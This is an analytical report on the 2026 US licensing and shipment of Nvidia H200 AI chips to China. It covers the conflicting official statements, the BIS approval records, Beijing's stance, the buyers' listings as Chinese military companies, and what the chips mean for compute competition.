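| US license | Affirmed, if "licensed" meant by Washington | Implied, but gave no number |
| Chinese permission | Affirmed, according to CNBC; absent from the quotations in other outlets | Denied, "as of yet" |
| Purchase order | Affirmed, from "many customers" | Did not mention orders; denied that anyone had bought chips |
| Manufacture | Said it was restarting | Did not mention it |
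| Shipment | Did not mention it | Denied any sale, and so by implication any shipment |

Lutnick was right about shipments, the issue that mattered most to Coons. Nvidia told investors in its quarterly report that it had shipped no Hopper data-center products, which include the H200, to China in the three months to April 26, four days after the hearing, and that it had not yet earned any revenue under the H200 licenses. It reported $4.55 billion in revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong, but that figure covers all its products, including any delivered outside China and Hong Kong.

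Huang had not claimed otherwise. Nvidia could restart production without having delivered any H200s, and the chips had to pass a US inspection before delivery. Even with every permission in place on March 17, a lack of deliveries by April 22 would not necessarily mean that anything had gone wrong.

The purchase orders are harder to reconcile with Lutnick's statement that the Chinese "have not bought any", because people often say they have bought something once they have ordered it. But a customer can cancel an order, and Nvidia had recorded no sales. If Lutnick meant completed sales, both men were telling the truth.

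There is still some tension, because Lutnick also said that Beijing had not let the companies buy, and it is unclear why "many customers" would place orders that their government would not let them complete. They may have assumed that permission would follow. The Chinese company source who spoke to Reuters in March described roughly that situation, saying that Nvidia was inviting orders while the buyer did not know whether Beijing had made a final decision.

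### Had Beijing given its permission?

China's position had already shifted at least once before Huang spoke. Earlier that winter, Chinese authorities reportedly told customs officers to block the H200 (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*). In late January, they approved a first batch of imports while Huang was visiting China. Two people told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent received permission to buy more than 400,000 chips in total, and that other companies joined a queue (*China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*).

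Freifeld and colleagues later described the January approvals as preliminary, with the conditions still to be settled, and added the AI developer DeepSeek to the list of recipients. In late February, Nvidia still said it did not know whether China would allow any imports, Axios reported. The approvals sound like the permission Lutnick said did not exist, but they evidently did not let Nvidia start shipping.

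The March report of Beijing's licenses may have described another step of the same kind, or a final approval that Beijing later withdrew. A May 14 Reuters report, carried in Daily Sabah's *US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms*, gives some support for a withdrawal. Its source said Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which suggests they had been prepared to buy and fits Huang's account of orders in March.

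The source said that changes on the American side had partly caused this shift but did not make clear what they were. Another source described growing pressure in Beijing to block the orders or vet them closely. China's cabinet, the State Council, had recently issued two regulations on supply chain security, and officials across the government were trying to identify foreign technology that the country depended on too heavily. Beijing also worried that someone might tamper with the chips during their detour through the United States.

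Neither source said when the companies pulled back. If they did so between March 17 and April 22, Huang could have been right about Beijing in March and Lutnick in April. Lutnick's phrase "has not let them as of yet" suggests that Beijing had never agreed, which does not quite fit that sequence, but he was speaking off the cuff about another government's decisions.

Nvidia's quarterly report is a reason to doubt that Beijing ever gave final approval. In the report, which also mentions a May 18 board decision, the company wrote that it did "not yet know whether any imports will be allowed into China," essentially what it had said in February, before Huang's press session. Nvidia can face legal liability for misleading investors in such a filing, so the statement deserves more weight than a secondhand account of what Huang told a television network. Beijing could still have given and then withdrawn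 approval between the two statements, but Nvidia gave investors no indication of this.

Nvidia's forecasts were just as cautious. Eastland and King noted that the company was still excluding Chinese data-center revenue from its projections on the day Huang said the supply chain was "getting fired up". It excluded that revenue again in May, when Beijing had not yet formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026).

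Most likely, Beijing had by March encouraged Chinese companies enough for them to place orders, but had not given the final permission they needed to import the chips. If Huang did tell CNBC that both governments had cleared the sales, he was probably treating a provisional approval as final. Lutnick described the outcome correctly, though he left out that Beijing had at least partly agreed in January. This explanation relies heavily on anonymous sources, and Beijing may instead have fully approved the sales for a short time in March.

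### Did the Commerce Department answer Coons?

It is unclear whether Lutnick replied to Coons. Neither the release from Coons's office nor Bloomberg's report mentions a reply, but both date from May 5, too early to rule one out. On May 14, a week after the probable deadline, Reuters cited Lutnick's April testimony for his view of the delay and did not mention a reply. He could still have answered privately or later.

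Members of both parties had complained at the April hearing that Lutnick was slow to answer letters. Jerry Moran of Kansas, the Republican chairman of the subcommittee, said he had received no response to a March 5 letter about broadband funding from him and two other senators. Van Hollen said Lutnick had met only one of four requests, and had done so the night before the hearing. Lutnick offered to "take another look" at one of Van Hollen's letters, according to Rev's transcript.

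Coons's request should have taken little research. He wanted two totals from the department's licensing records and an estimate of its plans. BIS was tracking its H200 licenses, and a summary of them from May 11 was marked "Approved, not shipped".

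## How many chips were licensed, and how many reached China?

The number of chips BIS had licensed became public on November 19, 2026, more than six months after Coons asked Lutnick for it. That day Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the bureau's records on AI chips for China. According to the committee, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips there and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Far fewer reached China. BIS still listed the approved chips as not shipped on May 11, and Nvidia's later revenue suggests that the company then delivered tens of thousands of H200s before stopping.

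### The licensing records

The figures come from a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026, three days before Reuters reported the approvals. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), citing the committee's documents, reported that applicants had requested 3,444,160 chips and that BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, so the approved total is an upper limit on the number of H200s. Given the summary's date, the period it covers, December 2025 through May 2026, is little more than five months, though news reports described it as six.

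The committee highlighted four buyers, whose quantities appear in *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle.

| Buyer | Main business | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | Games and messaging | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | Internet search | 43,000 | 4.9% |
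| BYD | Electric cars | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | | 607,868 | 69.1% |

All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which is probably why the committee singled them out. More than two-thirds of the approved chips were for other buyers, presumably including ByteDance and JD.com, which Reuters had named in May.

BIS approved 25.5 percent of the chips requested, but this rate does not measure how many applications it rejected. BIS could have reached about the same rate by approving a quarter of the chips in every application or by rejecting three out of four equal-sized applications.

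The total was probably higher than 879,868 by the end of the summer. Some requests may still have been awaiting a decision on May 11, and BIS kept issuing licenses after that. In July, Reuters reported that a unit of the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to get approval for Nvidia and AMD chips, according to AsiaOne.

### How the total compares with the May reports

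Reuters' sources had said that around ten companies were approved, each allowed up to 75,000 chips. That implies a ceiling of about 750,000 chips. The total in the records is about 130,000 higher, or 17 percent.

Tencent accounts for part of the excess, because it and its subsidiaries had approval for twice the supposed limit of 75,000 chips. But Baidu and BYD together were more than 100,000 below their limits, which more than offsets Tencent's extra chips. If none of the remaining buyers had more than 75,000, at least nine of them would be needed to account for the other 607,868 chips, making 13 corporate groups in all. BIS may have cleared more companies than Reuters' sources knew of, or Tencent may not have been the only one to get more than 75,000. AMD's licenses could also explain the gap, because the May report covered only the H200.

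In March, Eastland and King reported that officials were considering an overall limit of up to one million chips, which fits the total better. If officials adopted that limit and it covered AMD's chips too, BIS had used about 88 percent of it by May 11.

On December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network. Tencent and its subsidiaries eventually received approval for about a third of that number. Nvidia applied more than three weeks before BIS published its January rule, so it may not have known what limits BIS would set.

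The rule capped exports of each chip at half its shipments to American customers, which could have forced deep cuts regardless of what BIS thought of the buyers. To approve all 3,444,160 chips, BIS would have needed evidence that Nvidia and AMD had together shipped almost 6.9 million H200s and MI325Xs to American customers. For the 879,868 it approved, evidence of about 1.76 million shipments would have been enough.

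### Why Beijing held the chips back

A license was of little use to a Chinese company if Beijing did not want it to accept the chips. In May, Reuters' sources cited guidance from Beijing, its new supply chain security rules and its fear of tampering.

Washington had given Beijing reason to worry about depending on American chips by restricting the H20 in 2025 and then lifting the restriction within months. A Chinese cloud company that filled its data centers with H200s would need to buy replacements and additional chips for years, and American officials could cut off the supply at any point. The company would probably move more work onto a better chip, so a cutoff would do more damage.

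Beijing also wanted to protect its own chipmakers. China has long aimed for self-reliance in technology and has restricted foreign companies' access to its market as domestic firms became able to replace them. Lutnick gave this explanation to the Senate in April 2026. In December 2025, soon after Trump's announcement, White House AI adviser David Sacks had already said that China was rejecting the H200 in favor of domestic semiconductors, according to Particle.news' *Congress Demands H200 Export Rationale*.

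Both men belonged to the administration that had approved the sales, and the approvals looked less risky if the Chinese were refusing the chips anyway. But Reuters' anonymous sources described a similar reluctance, so the evidence doesn't come only from the administration.

Chinese factories could not make enough chips to replace the ones Beijing was discouraging companies from buying. In its December 2025 letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP argued that American controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced memory had kept Chinese firms from producing AI chips at scale. It cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the shortage was so bad that the government was rationing production at SMIC, a leading Chinese chip manufacturer, and giving priority to Huawei, which designs the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's products.

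The committee opposed the sales, so it had reason to stress how badly China needed the chips. But if the rationing report is right, it helps explain why Beijing neither fully approved nor refused the purchases. Every H200 that Alibaba installed would ease the shortage but might also take a sale from Huawei. A government that cared about both would let in some chips and hold back others, adjusting how many it allowed as Huawei's output grew. That would fit Beijing's provisional permission in January 2026, its discouragement of buyers in the spring and the modest deliveries that came later. This is an inference from Beijing's behavior, since Chinese officials did not explain their reasoning publicly.

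Beijing may have been willing, at least in January, to accept more chips than Washington would license. Its provisional approvals covered more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. By May, Alibaba and Tencent had American approval for a combined 225,000, so ByteDance would have needed approval for more than 175,000 for the three companies to reach Beijing's total.

### Shipments after May

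The first deliveries came between mid-May and July 14, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said that "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents have taken place" and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). "Equivalents" would cover AMD's MI325X, so AMD does not seem to have delivered many chips either.

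Kessler gave no figure in public. According to AsiaOne, he said the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status.

Sales had looked trivial four months earlier, but on November 17 Nvidia reported that the H200 and related chips had brought in $2.4 billion in China in a single quarter, according to Inquisitr.

The two statements are compatible because they cover different months. Nvidia's first fiscal quarter ended on April 26, and its quarters normally last 13 weeks, so the one it reported in November would have started in late July, after Kessler testified, and ended in late October. He could have been right in July that hardly any chips had arrived, and Nvidia could still have sold $2.4 billion worth by the end of October.

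The $2.4 billion in revenue would buy about 69,000 H200s at about $35,000 each, or 8 percent of the chips BIS had approved by May 11. That price is a guess based on the Senate Banking Committee Democratic staff's valuation of the cleared sales. At $25,000 each, the revenue would buy 96,000 chips, or 11 percent. Both estimates could be too high because the revenue includes "related" products.

Whether 69,000 chips is "very few" depends on the comparison. It is a small share of what BIS had licensed and an even smaller share of what Nvidia and AMD had requested, but it is nearly as many as BIS approved for Alibaba. By November, Kessler's description, "trivial", had been out of date for months.

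Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, Inquisitr reported, but that share does not measure H200 shipments. Nvidia had earned billions from such customers in the quarter to April 26, before it had shipped any H200s to China. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia. Those chips would not appear in the H200 licenses for China or in Kessler's count. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote in November that Nvidia "did nothing to assuage growing concerns" about sales to data centers that serve Chinese AI labs.

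The shipments had stopped by the time the records came out. Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo told CNBC that the company had "since stopped shipping H200s to China" but gave no date or reason. Patrick Moorhead of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy told CNBC that sales had been limited because Beijing had not authorized imports. That may explain why sales stayed so far below the licensed amount, but it cannot be the full explanation if Nvidia earned $2.4 billion. Beijing may have let some chips in without approving imports in general, or Nvidia may have recorded some sales before the chips crossed the border.

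Nvidia's decision to stop does not cancel the licenses. If Nvidia and Beijing both changed their minds, deliveries could resume under any license that had not expired or been revoked by BIS.

### Did BIS review the applications carefully?

People who read the same records disagreed about how strict BIS had been. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that BIS appeared to have granted the licenses "with little scrutiny", Inquisitr reported. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said the approvals raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had conducted "any serious national security review". But Stacy Rasgon, a senior analyst who covers Nvidia at the brokerage Bernstein, told CNBC that BIS had approved about one chip in four, and said, "It doesn't sound to me like they're approving everything they got willy nilly."

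Rasgon's ratio is correct, but it is weak evidence of careful screening. BIS could have arrived at it by capping quantities and approving almost every buyer. The published numbers somewhat fit that explanation. Alibaba got exactly 75,000 chips, the ceiling Reuters' sources had described, and Tencent's group got exactly twice as many. BIS would be less likely to arrive at such figures if it had weighed each company's needs and risks separately. A cap helps security by limiting how much computing power China gains, but it doesn't keep chips from the wrong buyer.

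Rasgon also called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. That comparison is sensible for an investor, but it has little bearing on Meeks's complaint about how BIS chose the buyers.

McGuire found it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list had received more than 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China. The four buyers in the table had licenses for 272,000 chips, or 30.9 percent of the approved total, so his figure is correct for licenses. The records do not confirm it for deliveries because they do not establish who received the chips that Nvidia later shipped.

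BIS and Nvidia defended the process. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that several government agencies take part in licensing decisions and that Congress had received information on both approvals and denials, which means the bureau had refused at least some requests. The Commerce Department pointed to its January rule, which applicants must satisfy to qualify for case-by-case review. Rizzo said the process "spanned more than half a year" and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

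Rizzo's "more than half a year" does not match the records very well. Nvidia filed its application for Tencent on December 19 and had its first license by late February. BIS had approved all 879,868 chips by May 11, less than five months after the Tencent filing. Rizzo's timing would be accurate only if it included later approvals, like those Reuters reported in July, or talks that began before Trump's announcement. The Information's sources had also said that Kessler pressed his staff to move faster.

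Every application rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to the committee's account in Inquisitr. An exporter that wants a license has a reason to rate the risk low, so the applications don't help much in judging the review unless BIS checked those ratings.

The January rule also bars companies on the Entity List, but BIS was slow to update that list. At the July hearing, Meeks criticized the Commerce Department for adding no Chinese companies to an export control list since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June, as AsiaOne noted, that the department was holding back from listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important, but enforcement would not automatically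 bar companies that BIS had decided not to add.

The strongest evidence for the critics came two weeks after the records, from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. He told the committee in a private interview that Kessler had sent him draft national security conditions for the H200 sales around early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which sent back edits. He then combined their views into one position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with several US agencies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

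Some of this has an innocent explanation, since the conditions required a lot of the buyers and BIS had reason to find out whether they would comply. Asking them through Nvidia is harder to defend, because Nvidia wanted the sales to go ahead and the buyers had an interest in looser terms. The committee claimed in its headline that the companies "helped write" the conditions, but in its summary it reported only that they proposed edits, not whether BIS accepted any.

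Strict conditions would also have little effect if nobody checked compliance after delivery. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026) reports that, according to Meeks, Teter told lawmakers he knew of no checks on H200s after they were shipped to China. BIS or other Nvidia employees could have checked without his knowledge. But by Meeks's account, Huang had testified that Teter had final responsibility for export rules and customer screening, while Teter described compliance as the job of "a group of people".

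## Are the approved buyers linked to China's military?

When Chuck Schumer said on May 14, 2026 that the buyers were "linked to the Chinese military", only Tencent, of the four buyers Reuters had named, was on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD on June 8, at least four weeks after BIS had approved chips for them. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together had approval for 272,000 of the 879,868 chips, or 31 percent. But a company can be on the list without working for the armed forces, and one that does may not use H200s for that work. There appears to be no public evidence that the Chinese military has used an H200 exported under these licenses.

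### What the list means

Section 1260H of the 2021 defense law requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate "directly or indirectly" in the United States. The Pentagon must publish the list every year until the end of 2030.

Section 1260H defines a Chinese military company broadly. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the definition covers commercial companies owned or controlled by, or merely affiliated with, certain Chinese military, security or other government bodies. It also covers contributors to "military-civil fusion", which *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes as China's strategy for removing the barriers between its civilian economy and its military. The Pentagon therefore does not have to show that a company has sold anything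 to China's armed forces.

The standard of evidence is also fairly low. The deputy secretary of defense makes the designations, and until 2026 the Pentagon published them without giving reasons, according to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026). A company can sue or ask the Pentagon to reconsider, but judges generally defer to federal agencies in such cases. WilmerHale noted that, as of June 2026, the Pentagon had successfully defended its use of the law. A listing is an official judgment, but it carries less weight than a court's finding that a company supplies the military.

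The direct effects of listing a company are mostly limits on what the Pentagon can buy. Listing does not ban chip exports to the company. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been unable to sign contracts with listed companies, and since January its contractors have needed a waiver to use a listed company's AI in their Pentagon work. An American contractor would therefore need a waiver to use an Alibaba model on a Pentagon project, but Alibaba could still buy the chips to train that model under a Commerce Department license.

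The listing affects exports indirectly. A separate regulation restricts sales to "military end users" in China, which it defines in its own terms. Kobes and colleagues explain that a listing is a red flag that requires an exporter to investigate before selling the company anything the regulation covers, though it does not automatically make the company a military end user. H200 exporters already had to certify that no military user was involved. After June 8, Nvidia would have needed better grounds to certify this for Alibaba.

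### Who was on the list, and when

The Pentagon announced on January 6, 2025 that it had added Tencent and others, including the battery maker CATL, to a list of 134 companies, AJOT reported. The list appeared in the Federal Register the next day and was still in force when Schumer spoke in May 2026.

The Pentagon had tried to replace the list three months earlier. On February 13, 2026, it posted an expanded version, then withdrew it within an hour, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026). It gave no explanation. The withdrawn version had dropped two Chinese memory-chip makers, and Kharon, a sanctions-risk research firm, reported that analysts speculated the omission was a mistake and perhaps the reason for the withdrawal. Otherwise the February list was almost identical to the one the Pentagon issued in June, so it almost certainly included Alibaba, Baidu and BYD.

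| Company | Added to the list | On the list on May 14, 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | January 2025 | Yes |
| Alibaba | June 8, 2026 | No |
| Baidu | June 8, 2026 | No |
| BYD | June 8, 2026 | No |
| ByteDance | Not listed | No |
| JD.com | Not listed | No |

ByteDance does not appear in the June notice, and JD.com is not among the additions that WilmerHale lists. Bloomberg's figures also suggest that neither was on the list by November. According to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), Bloomberg put the approvals for companies on the list at 272,000 chips, which equals the total for the other four.

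These dates weaken Chris McGuire's criticism of BIS that listed companies received more than 30 percent of the chips, because his figure is based on the list as it stood in November. When BIS approved the sales, Tencent was the only one of the four buyers on the list, and it accounted for 17 percent. But BIS can't claim to have been surprised about Alibaba, because it appears to have issued most of the licenses after the Pentagon's view of the company became available in the Federal Register on February 13.

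Schumer did not mention the list, so the dates do not contradict him. Elizabeth Warren's staff wrote in May that the Pentagon described some of the reported buyers as "Chinese Military Companies", but of the customers Reuters had named, the Pentagon described only Tencent that way.

### Do the companies work for the military?

The Pentagon's stated reasons for designating Alibaba, Baidu and BYD as Chinese military companies include little about military work. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) describes Alibaba as "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that supervises China's state-owned assets. It also calls Alibaba a contributor to military-civil fusion because of its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees industrial and technology policy. The notice gives the same two reasons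 for Baidu. It describes BYD as directly affiliated with the commission and connected to a military-civil fusion enterprise zone.

None of those three entries mentions the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Elsewhere in the notice, the Pentagon lists the shipping company COSCO as officially acting on the army's behalf and the drone maker JOUAV as directly affiliated with it. Jeanne Shaheen and her colleagues therefore went further than the Pentagon's later public explanation when they wrote in May that Alibaba had "direct ties to the Chinese military". The Pentagon may have stronger classified evidence, since the law requires it to publish only the unclassified part of the list.

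The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that a White House memo accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. Alibaba denied the claim, and the newspaper could not verify it. If the memo was right, Schumer's description of Alibaba was an understatement, and it is hard to see why the same administration approved 75,000 chips for the company six months later.

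The companies reject the label. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* (2026), Alibaba said it was "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and Baidu called the suggestion "entirely baseless". BYD said the decision "seriously contradicts the facts" and that it would use every feasible legal means to protect its interests. In January 2025, Tencent had called its listing a mistake. The Chinese embassy accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". All of them had strong commercial or political reasons to object, and a general denial does not show whether a cloud company has military customers.

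The House Select Committee on the CCP, by contrast, treated the listings as settled. In June it urged American companies to stop dealing with anyone on the list and said that those that continued were "enabling China's military ascendance", the Inquirer reported. By that standard, Nvidia should have canceled its Tencent and Alibaba orders even if the licenses allowed them.

Chris Coons's argument about Party and military control of private business implies that every Chinese buyer is a risk, including the unlisted buyers, which account for more than two-thirds of the approved chips. The stated aims of military-civil fusion partly support him. According to Kobes and colleagues, the strategy includes "encouraging or requiring" commercial companies to transfer technology to defense programs. The Pentagon said in 2025 that the Chinese military was seeking advanced technology from companies and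 universities that "appear to be civilian entities".

But the government's power to give a company orders is not evidence that it has done so. BIS also can't use Coons's argument to distinguish a sale of 4,000 chips to a carmaker from a sale of 150,000 to a cloud company. The argument is stronger as a reason to distrust a buyer's promises, because a company like Alibaba might sincerely promise to keep the military off its servers and still be unable to refuse an order from Beijing.

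### Would the military use H200s?

China's military has bought American AI chips before. *Silicon Twist* (2022), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu of Georgetown University, identified 97 AI chips in thousands of the military's public purchasing records. Nearly all were designed by American companies, including Nvidia. The number is tiny, and the purchases came before both the H200 and the 2022 export controls. Secret purchases would not appear in public records, so the true number was probably higher.

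The study casts doubt on Jensen Huang's July 2025 claim to CNN that China's military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. His reasoning makes sense for a weapon that has to work for decades, but less sense for training a model, because the military could keep using the finished model after losing access to the chips.

Warren, Schumer and five other senators wrote to Lutnick in December 2025 that China wanted H200s for purposes that included military and cyber operations, citing a New York Times article and an opinion piece in The Hill by the researchers Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul. In the letter, which is on the Senate Banking Committee website, they also asked Lutnick whether he agreed that H200s were widely used for advanced AI work with military applications, "including the development of biological weapons and offensive cyber operations".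 These claims are about what the chip can do, and would be equally true of an H200 that a Chinese company used only to recommend videos.

Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that China's military could use each chip directly. He gives no example of this happening. He argues more persuasively that H200s would ease the strain on China's supply of computing power for companies tied to the defense industry. If Alibaba moved its shopping software onto H200s, it could free other chips for a military customer. This would not break the terms of its license, which apply only to the American chips.

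On January 12, 2026, the day before BIS issued its rule, House members wrote to Lutnick asking how he would keep the chips from "entities connected with the Chinese military". Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Amo (2026), cited an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A military laboratory that needed a few hundred chips could perhaps get them from smugglers, so refusing Alibaba a license might not stop it. Legal sales would make more difference to a program that needed tens of thousands of chips in one place, because it would find smuggling much harder.

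### Could anyone check the license terms?

The main reply to these concerns is that the licenses forbid military use, including remote use. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that BIS had screened the buyers and refused some orders. According to FDD, he also said buyers had to accept inspections, but did not say whether any had taken place. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, later told lawmakers he knew of no inspections.

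Inspectors who visited a data center could check the chips' serial numbers against shipping records to see whether any were missing, but they would learn much less about who was using the chips. Customers can run programs on them remotely, and from the outside a military simulation may look much like any other job. To investigate, the inspectors would need the cloud company's customer and usage records, which the company could alter. They would also need Beijing's cooperation to visit at all. Chips that report their own location, an idea with support in Congress, would help find stolen hardware but would not show who was using the chips remotely.

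Model weights are harder still to control. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, so anyone, including a military laboratory, can download them. The January rule restricts transfers of weights trained on the chips when a buyer rents out computing power, so Alibaba would seem to need BIS's consent to publish a model it had trained on licensed H200s. To enforce this, BIS would have to find out which chips Alibaba had used for each model.

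Nvidia has publicly defended the sales on legal grounds, telling the Washington Examiner that its "limited shipments" were "legal and authorized by BIS", Inquisitr reported. That is a fair answer to an accusation of smuggling, but it does not show what happened to the chips after delivery.

Nvidia's handling of another customer, Megaspeed, raises doubts about how closely it tracks its products. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that BIS was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company connected to Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. According to the Republican majority's summary, Teter told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. He had Nvidia block sales to Megaspeed in October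 2025. Nvidia later blocked sales to others in Huang's network, but he indicated that it may not have told the manufacturers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia. None of this involved licensed H200s, but it suggests that BIS should not rely on Nvidia alone to notice when chips go missing.

### Maginfra and New Matrix

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's most concrete concern about diversion involved two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which Nvidia had named in its license applications. When the committee released the records in November, it described the intermediaries as "possible chip-smuggling fronts". Its chairman, Brian Mast, said, "Both are fake companies."

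An earlier New York Times investigation, published in Turkish as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), describes New Matrix's registered address as an empty gray shell in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, with wires hanging where the lights should have been. The building's directory did not list the company, which was 17 months old. New Matrix had nevertheless passed the Commerce Department's review and received permission to build H200s into servers.

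Company registration records linked New Matrix's owner to a Chinese private equity fund that the United States had put on a trade blacklist in 2024, according to 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*. Two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a cover for companies tied to the fund, but the government has not confirmed this.

The Times also found that Maginfra shared patents and staff with Inspur, which Washington blacklisted in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026). About two dozen companies had received licenses by then, including Zhejiang Yindun, which also had ties to military suppliers.

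Neither Maginfra nor New Matrix replied to CNBC's requests for comment, Inquisitr reported. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, worried that "neither the Commerce Department or Nvidia is doing the due diligence needed" to enforce the licenses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

An empty office is a serious warning sign in a company that is supposed to assemble valuable servers. But Maginfra may not be "fake", since its shared patents and staff suggest that a real business, possibly Inspur's, is behind it. If it is Inspur's, Maginfra could let a blacklisted company keep serving its old customers. That would defeat the rule against Entity List companies taking part in H200 sales, even if every chip reached Tencent or Alibaba as promised.

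Diversion to the military would be a different offense. An assembler receives the chips before the buyer does, so it could pass some on. BIS could detect a large diversion by comparing the number of chips Nvidia shipped to the assembler with the number installed at the buyer's data centers. There appears to be no public evidence that either company diverted, or even received, any H200s.

Teter confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use the two intermediaries, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. When lawmakers asked him about reports that the intermediaries might be fronts for smuggling, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. The committee published only a summary of the interview, so his reasoning is unclear. If he meant that Beijing could send the chips wherever it liked no matter who bought them, his view was close to Coons's view of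 Chinese business. Coons considered that a reason not to sell the chips, but Nvidia was selling them under licenses that made sense only if diversion within China mattered.

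## Would H200 sales shrink the US lead in AI?

H200 sales shrink the US lead in computing power, but Nvidia's deliveries in 2026 were probably too small to shrink it much. If Chinese companies had received every chip BIS had approved by May 11, they would have gained about 232,000 B300-equivalents, more than analysts expected Huawei to make all year. American buyers would still have acquired at least seven times as much new computing power as China. Nvidia's revenue suggests that only about a tenth of the approved chips arrived. Chuck Schumer's claim that the sales threatened the American lead is therefore much stronger if it refers to the chips approved rather than the chips delivered.

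### Why computing power matters

AI developers need compute both to build models and to run them. Training a larger model on more data takes more calculations, and researchers first run many experiments to find out which designs work. After release, extra chips let the company serve more customers or give the model more time to reason about each question. A company that is short of chips has to choose among these uses, so a Chinese developer with a popular product may have fewer chips left for building its next model.

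The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favors tight export controls, has made this case in detail. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) adds that a country with more compute can support more AI companies, and suggests that a lead in compute could reinforce itself if AI systems do more of the AI research.

The US lead in AI depends on more than compute. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) acknowledges that China trains more science and engineering PhDs than the United States and has several times its electricity-generating capacity, and that DeepSeek could match its American rivals' efficiency. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, nevertheless told the Senate Banking Committee that "the decisive factor is likely to be compute". DeepSeek's efficiency does little to weaken that claim, because an efficient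 developer also gets more out of each additional chip.

### How the H200 compares with other chips

BIS calculates total processing performance by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit calculations per second, for a score of 15,832. The B300, a top chip of the Blackwell generation, performs 15,000 trillion four-bit calculations per second, for a score of 60,000. By this measure, the H200 has about 26% of the B300's performance.

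| Chip | Total processing performance | B300-equivalents | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.04 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR, as announced in 2025 | 8,000 | 0.13 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 0.20 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 0.26 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 1.00 | 288 | 8.0 |

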